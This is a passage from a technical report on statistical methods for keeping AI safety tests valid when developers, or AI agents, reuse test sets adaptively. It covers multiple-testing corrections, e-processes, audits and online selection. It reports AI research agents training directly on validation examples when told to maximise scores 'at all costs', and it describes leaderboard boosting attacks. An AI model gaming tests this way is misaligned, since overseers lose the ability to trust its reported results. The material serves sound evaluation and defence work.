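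### Selection rules for corrected values

Multiplying by the number of histories makes each p-value valid again but does not control how the corrected p-values depend on one another. If twenty developers have each adapted to the same prompts, the organisation has little reason to assume PRDS, the positive dependence that the BH rule requires. Benjamini–Yekutieli is a better choice because it needs only valid p-values. The e-BH rule also works if the organisation divides each e-value by the number of histories. The e-value of the system that resulted is at most the sum of the e-values of all the systems that could have resulted, and for bad systems that sum averages at most 1,024, the number of histories.

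The organisation can still use the ordinary BH rule if it adjusts for the total feedback that shaped the pool. Suppose one laboratory submits all twenty systems after seeing ten pass/fail results in total. There are 1,024 possible sequences of results, and each leads to one fixed pool of twenty. If the BH guarantee would hold for each of those pools, running the rule at q/1,024 keeps the false discovery rate at or below q, because the overall rate is at most the sum of the rates for the 1,024 possible pools. Multiplying the p-values by 1,024 and applying the rule at q gives the same selection.

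With 1,000 prompts, none of these rules passes any of the twenty systems at the 10 percent level. A system with perfect results would need a test of 1,217 prompts to pass by itself under BH, 1,345 under Benjamini–Yekutieli and 1,520 under e-BH. Without earlier feedback, the number under BH would be 528.

If the twenty developers work separately and each sees only its own ten results, counting all the results together would give 2²⁰⁰ histories. Separate corrections followed by Benjamini–Yekutieli would require a much smaller overall adjustment.

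### Earlier methods for reusing data

Researchers developed counting histories and several other methods around 2015, mainly for scientists who analyse one dataset repeatedly and for organisers of machine learning competitions. Most of the other methods are less suitable for a bar as low as 1 percent.

#### The reusable holdout

Machine learning researchers usually train a model on one part of their data and check it on another part, the holdout set. In one simulation by Dwork and colleagues, an analyst had 10,000 variables unrelated to the answer. The analyst used the holdout set to help choose 500 of them, then measured the resulting model on the same set. The model appeared to be over 63 percent accurate, although no model could truly do better than 50 percent.

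Their solution, Thresholdout, compares each model's average scores on the training and holdout sets. If they are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the model has not noticeably overfitted. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

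In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false result, but it treated scores within about four percentage points of each other as close. That is accurate enough for a model that is right 50 or 60 percent of the time, but too coarse for a safety bar of 1 percent, because a system that failed 5 percent of the time could still appear to meet it.

#### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards. When a competitor submits a model, the Ladder publishes its rounded score only if it beats that competitor's previous best by at least a set margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best. Small lucky improvements therefore stay hidden, and a score can improve by the full margin only a limited number of times. In their proof, Blum and Hardt count the possible sequences of published scores, much as the correction above counts histories.

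For k submissions and n test examples, the Ladder limits the largest error in the best published score to the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). With ordinary leaderboards, the boosting attack can produce an error of the order of √(k/n), which grows much faster with k. But for the Ladder to guarantee an error within half a percentage point, the test set would need about eight million examples, before allowing for constants and logarithms.

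The Ladder also assumes that each competitor has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of data sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds.

#### Max-information

Max-information measures how much the feedback reveals about the test set. If it equals k bits, learning the feedback multiplies the probability of any particular test set by at most 2ᵏ. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing*, use it to correct p-values. To keep the chance of a false pick at or below α, the organisation passes a system only if

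p ≤ (α − β)/2ᵏ

where β allows for a small probability that the feedback reveals more than k bits. With k = 10 and β = 0, this is the same correction as counting 1,024 histories.

Max-information also covers feedback with random noise, which can take too many values to count. The noise must provide differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one item in the dataset has little effect on the probability of any answer. Rogers and colleagues extended the correction to a weaker and more widely used form of this guarantee. They also showed that the order of the answers can matter, because a short exact answer followed by a noisy one with only the weaker guarantee can reveal the entire dataset, even though each would be safe by itself.

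Adding noise works poorly when failure counts are small. Suppose the organisation adds enough noise to a failure count on 1,000 prompts to reduce the correction to about 46, with β at 1 percent. The standard method would change the count by an average of 20 failures, twice as many as a system at the bar produces. Reporting only whether a system passed is more useful and requires a correction of 2.

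### Feedback on several harms

A safety test often covers several kinds of harm, and developers want to know which ones caused a failure. Giving them this detail means later systems need more clean prompts to pass. If the organisation reports pass or fail on each of ten harms, one round reveals ten bits instead of one. After ten rounds, a system would need 7,195 clean prompts to pass a single test at the 1 percent bar, compared with 988 if the organisation had reported only the overall decision.

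Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that such feedback can also defeat the Ladder's protection. They consider a leaderboard that scores models on several criteria and lets users choose the weight of each. Developers submit k models, adapting to the reported scores, and the organisation must report the best score so far under any weighting a user requests.

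With a fixed number of criteria, the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches a multiple of log k, the amount needed grows in proportion to √k. For a million submissions, log k is about 14 and √k is 1,000, although the theory leaves out constants that could change the comparison.

The difference comes from how often a submission can set a record. With a single score, each record is harder to beat than the last. With two criteria, three models submitted in turn could have failure rates of 10 and 90 percent, 40 and 40 percent, and 90 and 10 percent. Each is the best so far under some weighting of the criteria, so each can reveal something new about the test data. The number of models that can take the lead like this grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Allouah and Duchi prove that the √k requirement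 remains even if the leaderboard shows only an approximate winner and no scores.

If users can compare models on only one criterion at a time, the requirement reaches √k only when there are about as many criteria as submissions. So an organisation could reveal less by setting a separate bar for each harm and reporting only the best result on each, instead of publishing every system's full results.

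#### Attacks on language model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi tested a version of the boosting attack on four public benchmarks with five to ten criteria. They used stored results for existing language models, so they could score any router between two models without running either. They split each benchmark's questions into one part for choosing the two models, one that the attacker could use repeatedly through the leaderboard, and one kept for the final check.

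The attacker submitted 32,768 random routers, or 2,048 on LiveBench, then combined the promising ones by majority vote. With single-score feedback, the attacker saw a router's score only if the router set a new overall record. With multi-criteria feedback, the attacker saw a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. A final router counted as a false winner if it ranked first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

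| Benchmark | False winners, multi-criteria feedback | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 95.2% | 48.5% |

Each percentage comes from 250 trials, and in none of them did the final router rank first on the held-out questions. Requiring a larger improvement before releasing feedback led to fewer false winners. On HELM Capabilities, a required improvement of half a percentage point lowered the false-winner rate to 66.8 percent with multi-criteria feedback and 8.4 percent with a single score.

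These attacks show that restricted feedback can still mislead an organisation badly. However, an ordinary developer does not submit thousands of random routers, and a limit on submissions would stop this particular attack. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often normal development runs into the same weakness.

### Automated development

AI agents can modify and retest a system hundreds of times without human involvement, which makes adaptive reuse more of a concern. In 2026, one group designed a rule for accepting changes in this setting, and another measured how much agents overfit.

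#### Accepting changes with REUSE

Sun and colleagues developed REUSE, a method for systems that improve themselves. In each round, an AI model proposes up to K changes. REUSE compares each changed version with the current one on a fixed test set, counts the tasks on which only one of them succeeds, and calculates how likely the new version's share of those wins would be if it were no better. If this p-value is low enough, the new version replaces the current one. The only feedback the proposing model receives is which change REUSE accepted, if any.

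If p promotions have occurred before round t, the number of possible histories is C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ. REUSE divides its total error limit among all these histories and all the candidates, so the chance of even one false promotion in the whole run stays at or below that limit. By round 200, with eight candidates per round and three earlier promotions, there are about 662 million possible histories. If the total limit is 5 percent, each candidate's share is about 10⁻¹⁷. However, the smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect is only about 2.4 times as large as in the first round, because it grows with the square root of the logarithm of the share's reciprocal.

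The experiment used a standard dataset on forest cover. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed changes to a program that predicted whether land had a particular type of forest. Each run lasted 200 rounds, and Sun and colleagues ran every method 30 times. They counted a promotion as false if it brought no improvement on 50,000 separate examples. With 2,000 test examples, the results were:

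| Method | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Final improvement, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote the best-scoring change | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Bonferroni | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

Nearly a fifth of the promotions under ordinary selection were false. The Bonferroni baseline, which adjusts for the number of tests but not for their histories, also made no false promotions, so the experiment does not show that the extra protection against adaptation was necessary. Bonferroni improved much more slowly, partly because it divides its error limit equally among all 1,600 possible tests, while REUSE allows more error in the first few rounds. With 10,000 test examples, Bonferroni's improvement rose to 6.90 points, close to REUSE's 7.19.

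Ordinary selection made 75 mistakes but ended with as much real improvement as REUSE, so most of those mistakes must have done little damage. This is reassuring for a developer who cares only about the final version, but less so if each promoted version goes straight to users.

The counting argument should also work for a fixed safety bar if the binomial p-value replaces the comparison between versions. REUSE limits the chance of any false promotion, so it is closer to controlling the family-wise error rate than the false discovery rate. Sun and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of rules, a proposer that sees only the decisions can eventually force a false promotion if the thresholds do not rise fast enough with the number of rounds and promotions.

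#### How much research agents overfit

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) studied agents built on Claude Opus that developed machine learning models for eight tasks, including image recognition, language modelling and predicting human preferences between chatbot answers. An agent wrote training code, received a score on a validation set and tried again, sometimes hundreds of times. In all eight tasks, the validation scores stayed close to the scores on separate data.

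The researchers suspected that the agents' successful strategies were too simple to contain much information about the validation set. To check, they had a second agent summarise each strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words) and gave the summary to a new agent that had the training data but no access to the validation set. The new agent matched the original result to within 5 percent at 38 of 41 points where the first agent had set a new record.

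In another experiment, the agent learned only whether each model beat its previous best. It did as well as, or slightly better than, an agent that saw full scores on all eight tasks. This suggests that developers may lose little useful information when an organisation limits feedback.

Because the feedback was one bit, Bertran and colleagues could also count the possible histories, about 14 million for 50 submissions with seven improvements. At the 1 percent safety bar, a system with that many histories would need 1,936 clean prompts. On the five classification tasks, the resulting 95 percent margins of error ranged from about 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points.

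The agents behaved differently when Bertran and colleagues told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs" and gave them the validation examples. For some tasks, the researchers also used smaller validation sets or deliberately mislabelled examples, which made memorising more rewarding. At 38 of 102 points, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the result on separate data. The agents often trained on the validation examples directly. New agents working from 128-token summaries reproduced none of these 38 results, but reproduced all but six of the other 64.

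An organisation might use this to check a safety improvement by testing whether a new agent can reproduce it from a short description. However, the experiment changed both the agents' instructions and their access to data, so it does not show how agents with the same instructions would behave if they saw only scores. The agents may also have seen some of the validation data in their original training, although Bertran and colleagues found no sign that they exploited it.

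### The record of ordinary benchmarks

Large public benchmarks have remained more reliable after years of reuse than the worst-case theory might suggest. Bertran and colleagues summarise two studies from 2019. In one, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image recognition benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models were noticeably less accurate on the new images, but improvements on the old sets mostly carried over to the new ones, so overfitting was probably not the main cause of the drop. In the other, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

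Blum and Hardt found something similar when they recalculated the rankings of a Kaggle competition on photo quality as if it had used the Ladder. The competition had 200 teams and 1,785 usable submissions, and the rankings hardly changed. Blum and Hardt suggest that developers who look only for a clear improvement over their previous best are in effect already following the Ladder's rules. Other proposed explanations are that competing models make similar predictions and that overfitting is harder when each question has many possible answers.

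This record is a good reason to keep using old benchmarks to compare models, but a weaker reason to reuse a safety test. A ranking can stay the same if every model loses a few points on new data, but a safety decision depends on the absolute failure rate. In the one-bit experiments by Bertran and colleagues, validation accuracy differed from accuracy on separate data by up to 1.9 percentage points. In the forest cover experiment, ordinary selection overstated the final improvement by 0.43 points. Both count as mild overfitting for those tasks, but an error of 0.43 points would make a system that fails 1.2 percent of the time appear to fail less than 0.8 percent of the time. The errors would probably be smaller for rare failures, because counts near zero vary less by chance, but much smaller errors could also change whether a system passes the bar.

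Some of the usual protections may also be missing. A safety test with only two outcomes lacks the protection that many possible answers provide. Developers have a strong commercial reason to pass, and fixing the failures a test reveals is a normal part of safety work. If an organisation sends developers the prompts their systems failed, even honest developers may end up with systems that handle those prompts and little else.

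The worst-case theory covers these developers, but it can require far more evidence than is needed for ordinary ones. An organisation that wants a guarantee has to use the corrections, because the milder results on record don't guarantee anything about the next developer. If it only wants to monitor progress between formal tests, reusing a benchmark without correction is probably reasonable.

### Hidden tests, limited feedback and fresh prompts

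Keeping the prompts secret prevents developers from training on them or filtering them out, but Allouah and Duchi point out that developers can still overfit through the results. Their attacker never saw a question from the reused set. Secrecy is also hard to maintain when a system runs on the vendor's own computers, because the vendor can record every prompt.

Limiting feedback complements secrecy. The table shows how many clean prompts a system needs to reach a corrected p-value of 0.05 at the 1 percent bar after ten earlier rounds on the same prompts.

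| What the developer learned in each round | Clean prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 299 |
| That the system failed, with the process ending at the first pass | 537 |
| Pass or fail, with the process continuing either way | 988 |
| The exact number of failures | about 9,400 |
| Which prompts the system failed | No number is enough |

The last row has no solution because each additional prompt doubles the number of possible answers in each round but lowers the probability of a clean test by only 1 percent.

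Fresh prompts remove the need to count histories, because a system cannot have adapted to prompts that did not exist when the developer built it. They also let the organisation give detailed feedback on the old prompts. But the new prompts must come from the same population and must not be close variations on the old ones, or the developer's knowledge will carry over. If every attempt is a chance to pass, the organisation must still correct for the number of attempts. A fresh set for each of eleven attempts would take 11 × 537, or 5,907, prompts, whereas a single hidden set of 537 would be enough if the developer learned only that the system had failed.

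Most organisations will probably want to give developers one set of prompts with full results, to help them find and fix problems, and keep a second set for the deployment decision. If the second set is new and the developer has only one attempt, the ordinary p-value is valid and any of the earlier selection rules can use it. If a system fails and the developer asks to try again, the organisation has to draw new prompts or start counting what the developer has learned.

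## Testing in stages and deciding on systems as they arrive

With fresh prompts, the organisation doesn't have to correct for what developers have learned, but someone has to write every prompt and score every response. So far, the organisation has given each system the same number of prompts and tested all twenty before deciding on any. It can save a lot of work by stopping a test once the result is clear, or by giving more prompts to the systems where they matter most. It may also need to decide on some systems before others exist. The ordinary p-value doesn't account for any of this, because it is calculated as if the length of the test were fixed in advance.

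### Stopping a test early

Suppose the organisation plans a test of 1,000 prompts but calculates the p-value after each one, and passes the system as soon as it is 0.05 or less. A system passes at prompt 299 if it has had no failures, at prompt 473 if it has had one, and at prompts 628, 773 and 913 if it has had two, three and four. A system exactly at the bar has a 5 percent chance of passing at prompt 299, and the later chances raise the total to about 12 percent. In a pool of twenty systems exactly at the bar, at least one would pass about 92 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent if the organisation calculated the p-value only at the end.

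With no limit on the number of prompts, a system exactly at the bar is certain to pass eventually. Statisticians have warned about this since at least the 1940s, according to Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (2022). The paper cites an anonymous survey in which 56 percent of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

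#### The e-process

An e-process is a running version of the e-value. It is a sequence of non-negative numbers, updated as results come in. If the system fails the bar, the value when the tester stops is at most 1 on average, as long as the decision to stop depends only on the results so far.

The e-value in the running example becomes an e-process if the organisation updates it after each answer. It starts at 1. Each safe answer multiplies it by about 1.008 and each failure by 0.2, so one failure cancels the gain from about 200 safe answers. A system with no failures reaches 20 after 373 prompts and 200 after 659.

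Ville's inequality limits the chance of error over the whole test. If the system fails the bar, then:

Pr(the e-process ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, imagine a tester who stops the first time the e-process reaches 20. Its value is then at least 20, but the average value when testing stops, counting tests that never reach 20, is at most 1. So at most one test in twenty can reach 20. Markov's inequality gives this limit for a single look at the evidence, and Ville's inequality extends it to any number of looks.

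| Failures so far | Prompts for the p-value to reach 0.05 | Prompts for the e-process to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 373 |
| 1 | 473 | 574 |
| 2 | 628 | 775 |
| 3 | 773 | 976 |
| 4 | 913 | 1,177 |

If the organisation checks after every prompt and stops at 1,000, a system at the bar has about a 4.5 percent chance of passing with the e-process. Even with no limit on the number of prompts, the chance stays just under 5 percent.

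Testing in stages has somewhat less power than the fixed test that allows four failures. A system with a true failure rate of 0.2 percent passes within 1,000 prompts about 90 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the fixed test. But testing in stages uses only about 570 prompts on average.

#### Stopping with a whole pool

The organisation can keep an e-process for each of its twenty systems and apply the e-BH rule at any time. Each e-process gives a valid e-value whenever testing stops, so the false discovery rate stays within its limit. At the 10 percent level, a system that passes alone needs an e-value of at least 200, and k systems that pass together each need at least 200/k.

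| Systems passing together | E-value each needs | Clean prompts each needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 659 |
| 2 | 100 | 573 |
| 5 | 40 | 459 |
| 10 | 20 | 373 |
| 20 | 10 | 287 |

The organisation can also extend a test that has ended. After 1,000 prompts, the two systems with three failures each had e-values of about 24 and needed 28.6 to pass under e-BH. Both will pass if they each answer 20 new prompts safely. A system at the bar would do this 82 percent of the time, but the guarantee still holds because most of the evidence came from the first 1,000 prompts and a failure among the new ones would cut the e-value to about 5. Extending a test this way with p-values would be another form of peeking.

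### Moving prompts between systems

A system that fails six of its first 200 prompts has an e-value of about 0.0003. It would need almost 1,400 safe answers in a row to raise that to 20, so there is no point in giving it the remaining 800 prompts of a standard test.

Zecchin, Park and Simeone (2024), in *Adaptive Learn-then-Test*, developed a method that decides after each round which candidates to test next. They designed it for choosing a model's settings, but it works in the same way for whole systems:

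1. Choose one or more candidates to test, using the e-values so far.
2. Test them on new data and update their e-values. The others stay the same.
3. Apply the e-BH rule to all the e-values.
4. Stop if enough candidates have passed or the budget has run out. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

For a safety bar of τ, the tester multiplies a candidate's e-value after each answer by 1 + μ(τ − L), where L is 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe answer. The tester can change the bet size μ between prompts, as long as the choice depends only on earlier results. The running example uses a constant bet of about 0.81, which gives factors of 1.008 for a safe answer and 0.2 for a failure.

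In Farzaneh and Simeone's experiments, the method usually tests the candidate with the highest e-value among those that have not yet passed. With a set probability, it instead picks one of them at random, so that a good candidate with an unlucky start gets another chance. They explain that the guarantee doesn't depend on how well the tester chooses. Poor choices waste prompts and leave good candidates undiscovered, but they don't cause more false picks.

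Zecchin, Park and Simeone tried the method on 20 control policies for a simulated running robot, with a 10 percent limit on the false discovery rate and up to 5,000 rounds of testing. The share of reliable policies the method found rose from 40 to 85 percent as it relied more on earlier results and less on random choice. With a limit on the family-wise error rate instead, the share rose from 32 to 85 percent.

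They also used the adaptive method to choose instructions for a language model, Llama 3 8B. A larger model wrote the candidates, and an instruction counted as reliable if it led to errors on at most 20 percent of inputs. The adaptive method found half of the reliable instructions in its first 1,000 rounds, while random testing found fewer than 10 percent. An organisation with a bar of 1 percent would need many more rounds, but dropping hopeless candidates early should still help.

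The paper states its guarantee for the positive false discovery rate, but the e-BH rule limits only the ordinary one.

#### How to choose the next system

Always testing the leading candidate can be inefficient, because it may be ahead only by luck or because it has had more tests. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection*, rank candidates by how fast their evidence has grown per test. For each candidate, their method draws a random number centred on that growth rate, with a wider spread if the candidate has had few tests. It then tests the candidate with the highest draw.

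They simulated 50 hypotheses, each with a 10 percent chance of being a real effect, and repeated every setting 500 times. Their method found far more of the real effects than uniform testing with the same budget. It generally beat the front-runner rule too, and its lead grew as testing went on. In an experiment that used ratings of 140 jokes to find the ones people disliked on average, it again found more than either alternative and kept the false discovery rate below its 10 percent target.

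These methods require a fresh random prompt for every test. If the organisation sees one system fail on a prompt and then decides not to give that prompt to a related system, the second system gets an easier test than randomly drawn prompts would provide, and its e-value is no longer valid. The organisation can give the same new prompt to several systems at once without this problem, because it chooses the systems before seeing any answers.

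### Searching for failures on purpose

Many testers choose the prompts as well as the systems. An expert who finds that a chatbot gives bad advice about drug doses will naturally ask it more questions on that topic. This finds problems quickly, but the share of failures among such prompts doesn't estimate the system's average failure rate.

Suppose 5 percent of real requests concern drug doses, and the system fails on 8 percent of those and 0.1 percent of the rest. Its true failure rate is about 0.5 percent, which meets the 1 percent bar. If a tester spends 90 percent of the prompts on drug doses, the system will fail on about 7.2 percent of the test prompts.

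The tester can correct for this if they know the probability of choosing each prompt. In this example, questions about doses are 18 times as common in the test as in real use, so each should count for one eighteenth. The other prompts are 9.5 times as common in real use as in the test, so each should count 9.5 times. The weighted failure rate is then about 0.5 percent again. *CELEUS* (2026) uses such weights to estimate a language model's average score from a fixed pool of questions. It also fills in predicted scores for untested questions, and its confidence intervals stay valid however often the tester checks them. It reached its target precision with 54 to 62 percent fewer tested questions than the methods it was compared with.

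A human expert who picks questions on a hunch cannot state the probability of choosing each one, so the results cannot be weighted by those probabilities to estimate average performance. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) instead test whether the system has a failure mode. They define this as a group of requests that makes up at least a chosen share of all requests and on which the system performs worse than a set threshold.

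#### Two opposed hypotheses

The audit tests two null hypotheses at once. The model's null is that no failure mode exists. The auditor's null is that the auditor's search method will settle on a failure mode within m observations and stay there. Rejecting the model's null means the auditor has found convincing evidence of a failure mode, while rejecting the auditor's null means the system has passed this particular audit.

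The model's null hypothesis is that the system is good, whereas the rest of this screening problem starts from the opposite presumption. Limiting how often that hypothesis is wrongly rejected protects developers from false accusations. Protection for users has to come from the auditor's null hypothesis, which is that there is something to find.

Each null has its own e-process. For the model's null, the auditor chooses a group, draws a request from it at random and bets that the system will do badly. If the system is good on every group, the auditor can't make money on average however they choose the groups, so they can choose on a hunch and stop at any time.

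Testing the auditor's null means betting that the system will do well on whatever the auditor chooses, and these bets start only at observation m. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance at rejecting this null any earlier. An auditor who has found nothing after half the budget might still find something in the other half.

#### Conclusions from about 20 observations

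In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues used GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and simulated AI systems that were worse at chemistry, especially at higher levels. They ran each audit 100 times. The adaptive audits detected the weakness much more often than audits that followed a fixed plan. The most powerful version sized its bets to the expected failure rate and spread its stake over many possible starting points, because an auditor usually needs time to find the weak group. An auditor who knew the weak group from the start could reach a conclusion in 15 to 25 observations.

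The other experiment was an audit of a real language model pipeline that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The data covered 81 notes and 28 categories of fact. The pipeline agreed with human reviewers 88 percent of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 percent across categories. The threshold was 83 percent. The adaptive auditor wasn't told the categories, but it learned to concentrate on the ones where the pipeline was least accurate.

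Twenty observations can be enough because failures are common within a weak group. If an auditor bets that a group has 58 percent accuracy instead of 83 percent, each error multiplies the e-value by about 2.5 and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.7. If the bet is right, the e-value reaches 20 after about 20 observations on average. Showing that a system meets a 1 percent bar still takes hundreds of observations, so quick results are mainly useful for rejecting systems.

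#### What a passed audit requires of the auditor

When a weak auditor finds nothing in a bad system, the test correctly rejects the claim that this auditor would find something. In the experiments, audits with a fixed plan often passed systems that had a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues warn that people could mistake such a result for evidence that a system is robust.

A passed audit supports a general conclusion only if the auditor eventually settles on a failing group whenever one exists. Under that condition, the two hypotheses provably become exact opposites as the budget grows, so rejecting one amounts to accepting the other. One suggested approach is to combine expert knowledge, which helps early on, with an automated search that eventually covers every group.

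The condition is hard to verify for an AI system that can receive an enormous range of requests, and the proof applies to an unlimited budget. The experiments also ignored any group that made up less than 5 percent of requests, and requests for help with a weapon would be far rarer than that.

An organisation could still use audits to screen a pool by calculating the auditor's e-value for each of its twenty systems and applying the e-BH rule to those values. This would limit the expected share of passed systems on which the auditor had settled on a failing group. That guarantee is weaker than a limit on the expected share that miss the safety bar.

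### Deciding on systems one at a time

A site that hosts AI models receives new ones every week and must decide on each without waiting for a complete pool or knowing how many will come. Statisticians call this online testing.

Passing each arrival at p ≤ 0.05 does not limit the share of bad systems among those passed, as the earlier examples of good and bad pools showed. An organisation can adapt Bonferroni's method by dividing a total error of 5 percent among all future systems, but the portions soon become tiny. In 2008, Foster and Stine proposed alpha-investing, which is less wasteful. The organisation starts with an error allowance, uses some of it on each test and regains some whenever a system passes. Regaining some is reasonable because a limit on the share of bad systems among those passed allows more bad ones as more systems pass.

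#### Five arrivals

The online BH rule uses the same idea and is simple enough to work by hand. Before testing starts, the organisation gives the system in position j a share γⱼ of the budget, and the shares for all positions add up to at most 1. After each arrival, it finds the largest k for which at least k of the systems so far satisfy

pⱼ ≤ k × q × γⱼ

and passes the systems that do. Each pass therefore raises the limit for every other system, including those that arrived earlier.

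Suppose q is 10 percent and the shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20, 1/30 and so on, which add up to 1 if they continue forever. Five systems from the running example arrive in this order:

| Arrival | Failures in 1,000 | p-value | Limit per pass (q × γⱼ) | Systems passed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.457 | 0.0500 | none |
| 2 | 4 | 0.029 | 0.0167 | none |
| 3 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0083 | 2 and 3 |
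| 4 | 3 | 0.010 | 0.0050 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.066 | 0.0033 | 2, 3 and 4 |

The second system's p-value is at first above its limit of 0.0167. When the third does very well, k rises to 2, the second system's limit rises to 0.033, and both pass. The fourth would have failed by itself, but it passes because k is now 3 and its limit is 0.015. The fifth would need a p-value of 0.0133 or less to pass.

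The ordinary BH rule, applied to all five systems together, would also have passed the fifth. The online rule is stricter because it reserves some of its budget for systems that may never arrive. If the organisation also had to reject systems permanently on arrival, only the third would pass. The second would already have been rejected, and the fourth would fail because its p-value would be just above its limit of 0.0100.

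The order of arrival matters, which developers may find unfair. With these shares, the twentieth arrival has a limit of 0.0019 even if seven earlier systems have passed, so it could have at most one failure. Flatter shares help late arrivals but make it harder for the first few to pass. The organisation has to fix the shares in advance and should prevent developers from choosing their place in the queue.

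#### Correlated arrivals and e-values

The proof for the online BH rule requires PRDS, the same positive dependence condition that the ordinary BH rule needs. An organisation meets this condition if it draws fresh prompts for each system that arrives.

Versions based on e-values need no such condition. An online e-BH rule passes system j if its e-value is at least 1/(k × q × γⱼ), where k is again the largest number that at least k systems can meet. Suppose R systems have passed in total. A bad system j among them adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion, and because it met its limit:

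1/R ≤ q × γⱼ × Eⱼ

The e-values of bad systems average at most 1 and the shares add up to at most 1, so the total over bad systems averages at most q. This total doesn't depend on when the organisation stops. The limit therefore holds even if someone looks back and chooses the moment when the share of false picks was highest, provided each e-value stays fixed once that system's test ends.

This protection makes it much harder to pass in a short sequence. In the example, the third system passes because its e-value is 621 and it needs 120. If two systems passed, the second would need 30 but has 4.8, and the fourth would need 100 but has 24. Only one system passes, compared with three under the online BH rule.

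### Withdrawing a pass

The simplest way to handle new arrivals is to rerun the BH rule on everything received so far, but this can reverse earlier passes. Liu, Xi and colleagues give an example at the 10 percent level in *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes*. A candidate with a p-value of 0.1 arrives first and passes. When a second arrives with a p-value of 0.2, the limits become 0.05 for the smaller p-value and 0.10 for the larger, so neither candidate passes.

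Conformal selection uses past audits to predict which candidates will succeed. Rerunning it over 500 arrivals withdrew an average of 5 to 14 earlier selections, depending on the predictor.

Their own method applies the online BH rule to conformal p-values. Selections are final, but a candidate that is not selected at first can still be selected later. This suits a laboratory that starts expensive experiments as soon as it selects a compound, and it would also suit a developer that publishes a model's weights.

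Conformal p-values do not satisfy PRDS, so Liu and colleagues proved the guarantee separately, assuming that past and new cases are exchangeable. In a test on hiring data with a 20 percent limit, the method stayed close to the limit and found more qualified applicants than a Bonferroni-style alternative. Liu and colleagues caution that the guarantee fails if the population changes over time, as it probably will when AI systems arrive over months or years.

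An organisation that runs its systems on its own servers can withdraw them, so it could rerun the ordinary BH rule after each arrival. The guarantee then covers the current list of passed systems at each step, but not all the systems that users have been exposed to. Suppose two independent systems arrive, both exactly at the bar, with p-values equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that a bad system is on the list is 10 percent after each arrival, but the chance that one has been on the list at some point is 14.5 percent after both arrivals, and it keeps rising as more bad systems arrive.

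#### New evidence about a passed system

Withdrawing a system because an unrelated one has joined the queue is hard to justify to its developer. It is easier to justify if the system has started to fail, but some of the methods above handle that case badly.

A system's e-value can fall if the organisation keeps testing it after it passes. For example, if a system is the only one to pass, with an e-value of 200, and one more failure lowers that to 40, it no longer qualifies. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) treats this as a flaw, because a researcher might regret having collected more data. It argues that a procedure should limit the false discovery rate even when it uses the highest e-value each hypothesis has reached. The e-BH proof doesn't cover this, since the highest value of an e-process can average more than 1.

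Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by not testing a system again once it has passed. Its e-value then stays fixed, so it continues to meet the threshold, and the list of passed systems can only grow. This is a sensible way to save prompts during screening, but after deployment it would let a system keep its approval without checking whether it was still safe.

The organisation can instead start a new test for each deployed system, this time with the null hypothesis that the system meets the 1 percent bar. The e-process tests this against the alternative that the failure rate has risen to, say, 3 percent. Each failure multiplies the e-value by 3, and each safe answer multiplies it by about 0.98. By Ville's inequality, if the system meets the bar, the e-value has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, however long the monitoring lasts. If the system really fails 3 percent of the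 time, the e-value reaches 20 after roughly 230 to 310 reviewed responses on average.

This test requires a random sample of responses from real use. If reviewers read only the conversations that users complain about, they are searching for failures again, and a system that meets the bar could reach 20 after only a few complaints.

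## Developers who choose what to submit

Developers decide which systems to submit and how often to resubmit a rejected one, and they can study the selection rule first. Their choices can change how many bad systems the organisation deploys, even if every p-value is valid.

### The winner's curse

A developer normally tries many versions of a system before submitting one. Suppose it has twenty versions, each with a true failure rate of exactly 1 percent, the most the bar allows, and tests them all on 1,000 practice prompts. The versions average ten failures each, but if their results are independent, the one with the fewest failures will have only about 4.6 on average. The developer may submit that version, honestly believing that it fails less than half as often as the bar allows. On 1,000 new prompts, it will average ten failures. This effect is called the winner's curse. The best score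 in a group usually overstates the quality of the system that earned it, because the score is partly due to luck.

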